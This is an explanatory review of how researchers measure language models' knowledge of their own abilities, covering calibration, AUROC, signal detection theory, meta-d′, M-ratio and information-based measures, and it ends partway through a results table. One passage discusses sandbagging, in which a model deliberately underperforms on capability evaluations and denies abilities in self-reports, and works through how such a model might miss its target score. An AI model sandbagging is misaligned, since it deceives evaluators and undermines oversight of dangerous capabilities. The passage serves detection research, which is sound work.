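# Measuring whether language models know what they can do: metacognitive signal detection methods

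## What it means for a model to know what it can do

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Psychologists study one narrow part of it closely by giving people a task, asking how sure they are of each answer, and comparing their confidence with the results. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked, a model will readily put its chance of being right at 90 per cent, or state that it cannot write a certain program. A capability self-report is a model's statement, in words or numbers, of whether it can do a task or how likely it is to succeed. How much to rely on such a report depends on several properties that are easy to confuse. A small made-up example shows how they differ.

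Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90 per cent, which matches its accuracy exactly. Model B gives 95 per cent to each right answer and 60 per cent to each wrong one, so its confidence is slightly too low for the right answers and much too high for the wrong ones. Model B's confidence ratings are still far more useful. A user with time to check ten answers could check the ten rated 60 per cent and catch every error, whereas with Model A the user would have to pick ten at random and would catch one error on average. This example is adapted from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), where the second model is less accurate than the first (80 per cent against 90) but its confidence is still the better guide to which answers to trust.

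A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its success rates. Model A is perfectly calibrated, so answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates. It is zero for Model A and 10.5 percentage points for Model B, so anyone choosing between them on calibration alone would wrongly choose Model A.

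Model B has metacognitive sensitivity: its confidence separates its own correct answers from its own errors. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Model B scores a perfect 1. Model A, which gives every answer the same number, scores 0.5, which is chance. Only the order of the confidence values counts here, so a model can be absurdly overconfident and still score perfectly. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100 per cent to every correct answer and 99 per cent to every wrong one. Real models fall somewhere in between. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show results for GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, on multiple-choice questions: an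 AUROC of 0.778, together with clear overconfidence. (AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task itself, which is why psychologists developed the corrected measures meta-d′ and M-ratio.)

Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Servajean and Servajean use "type 2 bias" as another name for calibration, but the two are worth distinguishing because calibration depends on both this tendency and the difficulty of the test. If Model A is given harder questions, gets only half of them right, and still reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration becomes very poor even though the model has not changed.

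Bias is also the easier fault to correct. Anyone with a record of Model B's scored answers can learn to read 95 as "right" and 60 as "wrong". Relabelling can't help with Model A, because its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But correcting bias requires scored answers from the same sort of task, and nobody has them for some of the most important tasks.

### Three questions that look alike

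Asking whether a model knows what it can do may mean asking whether it knows any of three things: whether a given answer is right, whether it would succeed at a particular task, or what kinds of task it can do.

Serious work on the first two in language models began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). To test whether a model could judge its own answers, they showed it an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". To test whether it could foresee success, they trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would answer correctly, as measured by 30 of its own attempts at each question. After training on trivia questions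 only, the largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Later models and results have superseded these, but the distinction between the two kinds of judgement has lasted.

The distinction between judging an answer and predicting success has lasted because the two call for different knowledge. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, whether an answer is right is a fact about the world, even when the model wrote the answer. Someone who had never heard of the model could check it. Predicting whether the model would succeed requires knowledge of the model itself. Researchers call an estimate made before any attempt "in-advance confidence", and it is hard to obtain from recent systems. Many of them work through a problem in hidden reasoning before they reply, so a model asked "could you solve this?" may solve the problem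 and then report on the solution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning allowance to zero in their single-step experiments to prevent this.

A model could also do well at "would I succeed?" by recognising which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry in a footnote and answered it only in part, by comparing two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 recent models and found that one model's self-assessments described another model's results about as well as its own. This suggests that much of what looks like self-knowledge is knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models in general, which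 is enough for some purposes.

When people outside the field ask whether a model knows what it can do, they usually mean the broadest question, which is about kinds of task and has the least direct evidence. "I cannot find security holes in web browsers" covers thousands of separate tasks, and no single attempt makes it true or false. Skill at judging single tasks doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. A model whose estimates all run 30 points too high might rank tasks from easy to hard without a mistake and still claim to be able to do a whole category of tasks in which it fails more often than not. Good self-assessment in one subject also doesn't guarantee good self-assessment in another. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, conclude from the literature that both calibration and sensitivity vary across tasks, subject areas and models. *The Metacognitive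 Profile Atlas* (2026) examines 33 models subject by subject on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU because a single overall figure could hide such differences.

Whether a model "can" do a task depends on how reliably it needs to succeed. A success rate of one in thirty is too low for a paying customer but high enough for an attacker who can keep retrying without risk. A useful self-report therefore has to refer to a specific success rate under specific conditions, including the tools and number of attempts available.

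### Where the confidence signal comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence signal from a model is to ask it for a number. This works with any chatbot, and the number needs no further processing. However, the numbers are crude. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78 per cent of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round values, so they can do little to distinguish an answer that is probably right from one that is almost certainly right.

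Token probabilities give a finer measure of confidence than stated numbers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. For a free answer, Cacioli averages the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in it. This average partly measures fluency, as Cacioli concedes, so a wrong answer that sounds smooth and familiar may get a high confidence score. Steyvers and Peters nevertheless report that token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. Some companies, however, do not give outsiders access to the full probabilities.

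Choices are a third source, and the one that researchers who study animal behaviour have to rely on. Steyvers and Peters mention rats that wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are more confident in. The equivalent for a model is a game with points at stake, in which it may answer or pass, or accept or refuse a task. Unlike a stated number, a choice has consequences, but it reflects both the model's estimate of its chances and its willingness to take risks. Two models that rate their chances at 60 per cent may act differently because one is more cautious. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, attributes part of the difference between models to the level of doubt at which they stop answering.

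These signals can disagree within one model, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. The disagreement also suggests a workable definition of honesty. Kadavath and colleagues use the word as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and more. For capability self-reports, it is more useful to define honesty narrowly and call a report honest if it agrees with the estimate implied by the model's other behaviour. An honest report can still be mistaken if that estimate is wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research on a closely related property called "faithful calibration", which compares stated confidence with the model's internal uncertainty rather than with its accuracy. Leading models largely fail those tests. Barkan and colleagues found closer agreement between reports and behaviour,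 with stated confidence strongly predicting which tasks a model would take on. The two results are compatible, since stated confidence can predict a model's choices well and still misstate its underlying uncertainty.

All of these measures are functional, meaning that they test whether a signal tracks success. They do not test whether the model experiences doubt or anything else. Servajean and Servajean call their approach "strictly instrumental" for this reason, and van Duijn and colleagues note that metacognition can in principle exist without consciousness. Liu and colleagues report that some researchers believe models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from human writing. Even if that is correct, a model's report is useful as long as it tracks success. The origin of the signal matters indirectly, because a pattern copied from human writing might fail on tasks that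 people have rarely written about.

### What the reports are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Testers cannot try every task, and a model's report of its own abilities might point them to some they had not thought to test. Bias matters most in this setting because a model that habitually claims too little would give false reassurance. Testers can seldom correct for this habit because scored attempts at the most dangerous tasks are scarce. Sensitivity helps less when a model fails at nearly everything in the test because, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) observes, confidence provides little information when answers are almost always wrong or almost always right. Self-knowledge can also make a model more dangerous. Barkan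 and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so a model that foresees its own failures is more useful to an attacker.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. A model that hides an ability in the test has the same reason to deny it in a self-report, so honesty matters most for detecting sandbagging. A mismatch could expose it, for instance if the model fails questions on which its token probabilities or its choices point to success. Poor self-knowledge may also help testers. In an earlier essay, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut work out what happens when an overconfident model aims for a particular low score. Suppose the target is 40 per cent and the model predicts that it would score 80 per cent with full effort. It then makes a real attempt at half of the questions. If its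 true success rate is 50 per cent, it scores 25 per cent, well below the target and perhaps low enough to raise suspicion.

Deferral is declining a task or handing it to a person or another system. It works by setting a confidence threshold and acting only above it, so sensitivity matters most. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the break-even point is a 90 per cent chance of success. A user who knows from past results that a model is overconfident can demand a higher stated figure, but no threshold helps if successes and failures receive the same confidence. Bias also becomes serious when the model sets its own threshold, because an overconfident model will then take on tasks it should have refused. A model that recognises only what is hard for all models can still send the right cases to a human expert, but it gives little help in choosing between two models,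 because knowing that a question is hard for both does not show which would do better.

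## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from bias, and how well its measures hold up

Signal detection theory describes how an observer makes decisions from uncertain evidence. Psychologists use it to separate an observer's tendency to favor one answer from the ability to distinguish two kinds of stimulus. They later extended it to confidence ratings, which gave them a way to correct for the effect of task skill on AUROC.

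### Sensitivity and criterion in the task itself

Suppose a model labels sentences from customer reviews as complaints or praise. This labeling is the type 1 task. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives the model evidence in the form of a single number, x, which tends to be higher for complaints. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −d′/2 for praise and +d′/2 for complaints. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so d′, the type 1 sensitivity, is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The model answers "complaint" whenever x exceeds a criterion, c.

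Nobody can observe x, but anyone can count the answers. The hit rate H is the share of complaints that the observer labels as complaints, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of praise that it wrongly labels as complaints. Let Φ(v) be the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value v. Then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion back into a position on the bell curve. Applying it to both lines gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′:

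d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 (z(H) + z(F))

A model with a hit rate of 84.1 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15.9 per cent has z values of 1 and −1, so its d′ is 2 and its criterion is 0. Suppose someone then tells the model to be careful about classifying customers' comments as complaints, and its criterion rises to 1. The hit rate drops to 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 2.3 per cent. The z values are now 0 and −2, so d′ is still 2. With equal numbers of complaints and praise, accuracy falls from 84 to 74 per cent because the criterion has changed, even though the model's ability to tell them apart has not.

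### Applying the same idea to confidence

A confidence rating is a type 2 judgement, a judgement about one's own type 1 answer. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a table that counts high and low ratings separately for correct answers and errors. A correct answer with high confidence is a type 2 hit, and an error with high confidence is a type 2 false alarm. The table below gives these figures for three made-up models, unrelated to Models A and B in the opening example. Each has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, so each gets about 841 of 1,000 sentences right and 159 wrong.

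| | High confidence when correct | High confidence when wrong | High confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59.4% (500 answers) | 14.3% (23 answers) | 52.3% |
| Model B | 59.4% (500 answers) | 35.7% (57 answers) | 55.7% |
| Model C | 90.1% (758 answers) | 61.0% (97 answers) | 85.5% |

Model C looks overconfident, since it reports high confidence on most of its mistakes. The gap between its two rates is 29 percentage points, much closer to Model B's 24 than to Model A's 45. By this simple comparison, C seems to have rather poor insight into its own errors. Fleming and Lau warn that the correlation coefficients psychologists long used to measure such insight share this comparison's weakness, because they also shift when a person becomes more or less inclined to report high confidence.

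Putting the type 2 rates into the formula for d′ does not solve the problem. The resulting "type 2 d′" is 1.30 for Model A, 0.60 for B and 1.01 for C, so it still ranks C below A, although the two use their evidence equally well (as the arithmetic further on shows). The formula fails because it assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. They don't, because the criterion cuts each of the original normal distributions in two, and the pieces are not normal. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* that, for an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, type 2 d′ could be 0.40 or 0.95 depending only on where the observer put the criterion and the confidence thresholds. These settings were not extreme, and more extreme ones could make type 2 d′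 negative.

The type 2 ROC curve does not rely on the assumption about bell curves. It plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false-alarm rate for every definition of "high confidence". With a four-step scale, a researcher first counts ratings of 2 and above as high, then 3 and above, then only 4, and gets a point on the curve each time. The area under the curve is the AUROC. Models A and C lie on the same curve, so one observer with a three-step scale could have produced both points. Model B lies below that curve. It gives high confidence to 35.7 per cent of its errors and 59.4 per cent of its correct answers. An observer on the curve for A and C who gave high confidence to the same share of errors would give it to 78.6 per cent of correct answers.

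### Why skill at the task limits self-knowledge

The area under the curve still depends on d′. Fleming and Lau illustrate this with someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half of the answers are correct, but only by luck, and the person has no information that distinguishes the correct guesses from the incorrect ones. Metacognitive sensitivity must therefore be zero as well.

Above chance, the best guide to whether an answer is right is the distance between x and the criterion. With the criterion at 0 and equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, the probability that an answer is correct is

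P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′ |x|))

because exp(d′x) is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at x. When d′ is small, even a large distance says little. An ideal observer, meaning one that bases its confidence on all of this evidence, reaches an AUROC of about 0.66 at a d′ of 1, 0.80 at a d′ of 2 and 0.90 at a d′ of 3. A score of 0.70 would thus be better than the theory allows in the first case and poor in the last.

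Models A and C have the same information, but Model C has a lower threshold for reporting high confidence. Model A reports high confidence when x is more than 1 away from the criterion, where the formula gives at least an 88 per cent chance of being right. Model C does so when x is more than 0.3 away, where the chance is at least 65 per cent.

### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau published a way to correct for skill in 2012. Their method uses the confidence ratings to find the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce them, a value they called meta-d′. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so it can be divided by d′. The result, called the M-ratio or metacognitive efficiency, is the share of the available evidence that the confidence ratings reflect.

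The fitting procedure runs as follows.

1. Calculate d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates, and record the position of the criterion relative to d′ (c divided by d′).
2. Separate the "complaint" answers from the "praise" answers. Within each group, find the share of correct answers and the share of errors that received high confidence. This gives four observed rates.
3. Choose a trial value, m, for meta-d′. Put the criterion in the same relative position as before, and choose a confidence threshold on each side of it.
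4. Calculate the four rates that an ideal observer with these settings would produce.
5. Adjust m and the thresholds until the predicted rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. One version minimises the sum of the squared differences, and another maximises the likelihood of the data.
6. Divide the resulting meta-d′ by d′.

Step 2 keeps the two answers separate because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, the pooled rates do not determine a single value of meta-d′. A longer rating scale adds more thresholds on each side.

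The made-up models are symmetrical, so both sides give the same result and two equations are enough. If t is the distance from the criterion to the confidence threshold, then

type 2 hit rate = Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2)

The denominators are the probabilities of being right and of being wrong, and the numerators are the probabilities of each outcome with x beyond the confidence threshold.

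For Model A, m = 2 and t = 1 fit exactly. Model B has the same type 2 hit rate, so m = 2 would again require t = 1. Those values predict a type 2 false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent, but the observed rate is 35.7 per cent. Lowering m to 1.5 and adjusting t to keep the hit rate fixed raises the prediction to 24.1 per cent, and m = 1 with t = 0.725 fits exactly. Model C requires m = 2, like Model A, but with t = 0.3.

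| | m | t | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false-alarm rate | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 0.50000 / 0.84134 = 0.594 | 0.02275 / 0.15866 = 0.143 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.725 | 0.41099 / 0.69146 = 0.594 | 0.11029 / 0.30854 = 0.357 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| Model C | 2 | 0.3 | 0.75804 / 0.84134 = 0.901 | 0.09680 / 0.15866 = 0.610 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

Model B answers like an observer with a d′ of 2, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, who would get 69 per cent of the sentences right. Fleming and Lau would say that Model B loses half the evidence between the answer and the rating. They add that meta-d′ can't identify the cause. The evidence may have become noisier by the time of the rating, or the confidence thresholds may vary from trial to trial.

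Model C does not have this problem. With a finer rating scale, it could separate answers given with 88 per cent confidence from those given with 65 per cent, and a user could then apply Model A's stricter standard to its ratings.

The usual measure of metacognitive bias is average confidence, or here the share of answers given with high confidence. Romanazzi, Pasini and colleagues (2026), in *Building worlds of your own*, object that this number partly reflects the type 1 criterion. Someone who says "complaint" only on strong evidence may show unusual confidence levels for that reason alone. They propose instead taking the distance from criterion to threshold in the meta-d′ fit and dividing it by meta-d′. This gives 0.50 for Model A and 0.15 for Model C, which captures the difference between them. However, it gives 0.73 for Model B, which ranks B as the most cautious of the three even though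 it reports high confidence slightly more often than A. Dividing by meta-d′ makes a model with poor insight appear reluctant to report high confidence, so the index is not obviously an improvement when models differ in sensitivity.

### How the measures performed in simulations

For an ideal observer, meta-d′ equals d′ by construction, so finding them equal there is not evidence that the measure works. Barrett and colleagues therefore simulated observers who depart from the ideal. In one simulation, the evidence shrank towards zero and picked up noise between the answer and the confidence rating. Meta-d′ was below d′, as it should be, and changed little when they moved the criterion and the confidence thresholds. In another, the observer kept gathering evidence after answering. Meta-d′ was then above d′ in every case, but it varied more with the thresholds.

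The type 2 ROC curve held up less well because its shape depended strongly on the type 1 criterion, even for an ideal observer. The area under it was greatest for an observer who gave the same answer on almost every trial, so a language model that says "yes" to nearly everything could get a misleadingly high AUROC.

Estimates of meta-d′ are unreliable when each person answers few questions. Barrett and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who answered 50 questions each, with a d′ of 0.91 and a true meta-d′ of 0.44, 0.85 or 1.54. Estimates of meta-d′ varied more than estimates of d′. The average meta-d′ estimate was too high when the analysis kept nearly everyone, and too low when it excluded people with any rate below 5 or above 95 per cent. In another simulation with 300 questions per person, the average error was close to zero.

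When rates are close to 0 or 1, a handful of answers can change the result a lot, because z is very steep there. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent changes z by 0.03, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent changes it by 0.27. Strong language models often produce rates this extreme, since they may get nearly every question right or give nearly every answer the same high rating.

### How the measures performed on human data

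*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the most thorough test on people. It compares 17 measures on six data sets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. All six involve two-choice perceptual tasks, such as deciding which of two squares contains more dots. Rahnev left out 58 of 1,091 participants, mostly because they scored below 60 or above 95 per cent or gave the same response nearly every time.

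To check that each measure responds to metacognition, Rahnev corrupted the data, lowering confidence by one point on some correct trials and raising it by one point on some errors. All 17 measures fell. In one data set, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2 per cent of trials altered, and to 0.72 with 6 per cent. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise in detecting the change. Meta-uncertainty, which comes from a model in which people are unsure how noisy their own evidence is, was a little over half as precise as the others.

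A good measure should stay the same when only the difficulty of the items changes. Rahnev tested this on three data sets, one with 20 people who each completed 2,800 trials and two with 466 and 484 people who completed 210 each. A separate analysis examined metacognitive bias by relabelling existing ratings. Merging the bottom two steps of a four-step scale produces generally low ratings, and merging the top two produces generally high ones. Both sets come from the same trials, so a measure unaffected by metacognitive bias should give the same result for each.

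The table shows average effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Meta-noise comes from a model in which the confidence thresholds vary randomly from trial to trial.

| Measure | Change from hard to easy items | Change from low to high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
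| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

AUROC and meta-d′ depend heavily on difficulty, so when two language models differ in accuracy, their AUROCs are weak evidence of which has better insight. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of the effect but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau mention for cases where d′ is small, overcorrects much more, and Rahnev advises against using it for this purpose. AUROC is bias-free in theory, as Fleming and Lau describe it, but the figures for bias show that it is not bias-free for these ratings.

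Rahnev also tested whether the type 1 criterion affects the measures, and found no strong effect on any of them. That test had only ten participants, who used a two-step confidence scale, so it can't rule out the dependence that Barrett and colleagues derived mathematically.

Evidence from a reasoning task agrees with the perceptual data. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates 90 pattern puzzles with two possible solutions each, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after every answer. Meta-d′ had a correlation of 0.66 with d′. The correlation between M-ratio and d′ was only −0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. Before calculating the M-ratio correlation, the researchers had to drop six people whose M-ratios were extremely high because they had been divided by a d′ near zero.

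The same participants also estimated their overall results at the end, and the weakest overestimated themselves most, which is the Dunning–Kruger effect. In their individual ratings, however, weaker participants were less confident than stronger ones and their M-ratios were no worse, so these ratings did not suggest that they lacked insight. McIntosh and colleagues found that differences in performance alone best explained the overestimation pattern. Fleming and Lau had already argued that a single overall rating cannot separate sensitivity from bias. This seriously limits what capability self-reports can show, because a model that calls itself good at chemistry has given only a single overall rating. Measuring its insight requires many chemistry tasks, each with a rating and a known result.

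### Reliability and the case for M-ratio

Rahnev measured split-half reliability by comparing each person's odd-numbered trials with their even-numbered ones. The average correlation was 0.86 with 100 trials in each half, but only 0.42 with 50. Test–retest reliability, which compares the same person on different days, was poor. For M-ratio it was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The uncorrected measures did better, reaching 0.75 in the best case. Rahnev suspects this is largely because they depend on d′, which is itself fairly stable, at 0.84. Only one data set, with 70 people tested over six days, was suitable for the test–retest analysis.

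These figures matter most for studies that compare individuals, which include rankings of language models by M-ratio. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per participant for such studies, which is easy to achieve with a model because it can answer thousands of questions. But asking more questions of one kind, under one prompt, would not show whether the ranking would hold under a different prompt, just as a long session on one day doesn't show how a person will do on another.

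Rahnev still regards M-ratio as a reasonable default, chiefly because no other measure is clearly better. Most of the others depend heavily on task difficulty, depend more on bias, or are less precise. Meta-noise and two ratios based on older correlation measures perform about as well as M-ratio, but the two ratios offer no advantage large enough to justify abandoning an established measure. The case for meta-noise is stronger because it is based on an explicit account of how confidence goes wrong, and Rahnev expects measures of this type to replace M-ratio eventually. For now, meta-noise takes more computation, and when the paper appeared it was available only as Matlab code.

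Rahnev recommends using several measures together. M-ratio rises slightly with higher confidence ratings and meta-noise falls, so a difference that appears in both measures is unlikely to come from bias. Rahnev also recommends fairly easy tasks, with d′ above 1 (about 69 per cent correct), to avoid dividing by a very small number.

### Unequal variance and values above 1

The formulas so far assume that both kinds of stimulus produce equally variable evidence. Barrett and colleagues consider this assumption safer when the observer chooses between two categories than when it judges whether something is present. Finding bugs in code is a task of the second kind. Programs without a bug may look much alike, while bugs range from glaring to nearly invisible, so the evidence varies more when a bug is present. The same distance from the criterion then means different things for "bug" and "no bug"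 answers, and a fit that assumes equal variability can make this difference look like a fault in metacognition.

Researchers can't detect unequal variance from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, but they can from confidence ratings, because each step of the scale acts as an additional criterion and yields another pair. When Barrett and colleagues doubled the spread for one kind of stimulus, meta-d′ became more variable, but in almost all cases it still fell below d′ for decayed evidence and above it for enhanced evidence, as it should. Rahnev assumed equal variance in all the calculations for the ratio and difference measures, so the figures in the table might change without that assumption.

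An M-ratio above 1 seems to mean that an observer has more information about its answers than it used in giving them. People sometimes notice a slip a moment after making it, and a language model that continues to reason after answering may find a mistake. An ideal observer without new information could never detect its own mistake, because it would have chosen the other answer if it had thought its own more likely to be wrong.

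Mixed difficulty can produce the same result with no extra insight. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) reworks an extreme case from Rahnev and Fleming in which an observer either knows the answer or guesses. Suppose it knows 68.3 per cent of the answers and gets half of its guesses right. Its accuracy is 84.1 per cent, the same as the three models above. If it reports high confidence only when it knows the answer, then 81 per cent of its correct answers receive high confidence and none of its errors do. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 that gave high confidence to 1 per cent of its errors would give it to only about 20 per cent of its correct answers. Only a very large meta-d′ can fit the observer's ratings, although recognising a guess as a guess takes little introspection.

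Rahnev therefore warns against reading values above 1 as a gain in evidence, or values below 1 as a loss, without checking for other causes. The simplest precaution is to keep difficulty constant. This is harder with factual questions than with dots on a screen, because one model may easily answer a question that another can only guess at.

Newer models, including meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, can handle several difficulty levels at once, but these two cannot represent an observer who gains information after answering. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* includes separate terms for noise that degrades confidence and for extra information that improves it. All of these models still require a two-choice task, and M-ratio fails on open-ended questions, as later reanalyses of language-model data show.

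### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan proposes a measure that makes no assumption about bell curves. It asks how much the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. For a probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and zero when the outcome is certain. If p is overall accuracy, w_k is the share of answers at confidence level k, and p_k is the accuracy of those answers, then

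meta-I = h(p) − Σ w_k h(p_k)

Dayan illustrates the calculation with a participant who judged the tilt of a striped pattern 998 times and was right 855 times. Without the confidence ratings, the uncertainty about whether an answer was right is 0.593 bits. Of 420 high-confidence answers, 415 were right, which leaves 0.093 bits of uncertainty. Of 578 low-confidence answers, 440 were right, which leaves 0.793 bits. Meta-I is therefore 0.593 − (420/998 × 0.093) − (578/998 × 0.793), or about 0.094 bits.

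For the three made-up models, the same formula gives 0.085 bits for A, 0.022 for B and 0.053 for C. Models A and C have equal M-ratios, but someone who sees only "high" or "low" learns less from C because most of its ratings are "high". M-ratio estimates how good the evidence behind the ratings is, while meta-I measures how much a reader can learn from the ratings as given. Meta-I is often more useful for deferral, where a person or a program has to act on the reports, and M-ratio is more useful for judging whether a model could give better reports with a different scale or prompt.

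Meta-I, unlike M-ratio, is also higher when a rater makes good use of more confidence levels. In the tilt experiment, meta-I rose as Dayan divided the ratings into more levels, but it stopped rising long before the number of levels reached the roughly 500 values participants could choose from. Small samples can bias estimates of measures like meta-I, and Dayan corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the data.

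Like AUROC, raw meta-I depends on how hard the task is. It is low when d′ is near zero, because the observer has little evidence, and when d′ is very high, because hardly any uncertainty is left to remove. Dayan suggests two corrections. The first divides meta-I by the value for an ideal observer with the same d′, and it agreed closely with M-ratio on the tilt data. The second divides meta-I by the total uncertainty, h(p), which gives the fraction of that uncertainty the ratings remove.

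The two corrections give different results when the rater has information of its own. Dayan simulated a decision-maker with a d′ of 1, together with a rater who saw a noisy copy of the decision-maker's evidence and an independent clue. With a weak clue, the M-ratio was 1.7 and the ratings removed 12 per cent of the uncertainty. With a strong clue, the M-ratio was 4.5 and they removed 70 per cent. In the weak-clue case, the ratings left most of the uncertainty in place despite the high M-ratio, which is relative to a rather poor decision-maker.

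### Whether efficiency carries over between tasks

If metacognitive efficiency were a general trait, testers could measure it on safe tasks and assume it was similar on dangerous ones. Studies of people partly support the idea that it is general. Earlier experiments mostly found no significant correlation between people's efficiency on memory tasks and on visual tasks, but they were small, with 23 to 52 participants, and often compared tasks with different formats. The low test–retest reliability that Rahnev reports could also hide a real correlation.

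Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults on four two-choice tasks: remembering word pairs, general knowledge, comparing numbers of dots, and a working-memory task with letters and digits. Each task had 40 trials, and participants rated their confidence after every answer. Since 40 trials are too few for a good individual estimate, the researchers fitted everyone's data together in a hierarchical model, which uses the group's data to steady each person's estimate and allows for the remaining uncertainty.

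The correlations between tasks in M-ratio ranged from 0.28, for word pairs and dots, to 0.69, for general knowledge and dots. Five of the six were clearly above zero. M-ratios were correlated even between tasks on which skill was not, so general ability does not explain the correlations. Average confidence was also correlated across tasks, at between 0.19 and 0.39.

The strength of the result depends on the statistical model. When Mazancieux and colleagues estimated each person's M-ratio separately, the correlations shrank to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two remained significant. In their simulations, the hierarchical method recovered known correlations more accurately with 40 trials per task, and the two methods performed alike with 400. That is a good reason to prefer the larger hierarchical estimates, though the researchers call for a replication with more trials. They had planned to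 use AUROC but switched to M-ratio after collecting the data, a change they disclose and justify by the differences in difficulty between the tasks.

Even taken at face value, the correlations imply that efficiency on one task accounts for about 8 to 48 per cent of the variation on another. They also don't reflect the level of people's scores, only how people rank relative to each other. The group was markedly more efficient on both memory tasks than on the dots, so someone could rank near the top on both kinds of task and still have much less reliable confidence on the dots.

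## Experiments with confidence ratings

The rating experiments that psychologists run on people can be run on a language model with little change. Of the experiments on language models, Servajean and Servajean's comes closest to meeting the assumptions behind meta-d′.

### Three models on three simple tasks

The experiment used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all from 2025. In the sentiment task, the model decided whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative. In the speech task, it decided whether a sentence came from a spoken or a written source. For the missing-word task, the researchers deleted one "the" from about half of the sentences, and the model decided whether a "the" was missing.

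The model received each sentence in a new conversation and gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 10,000 sentences per task, or 20,000 for sentiment, where errors were so rare that simulations suggested using a larger sample.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
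| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
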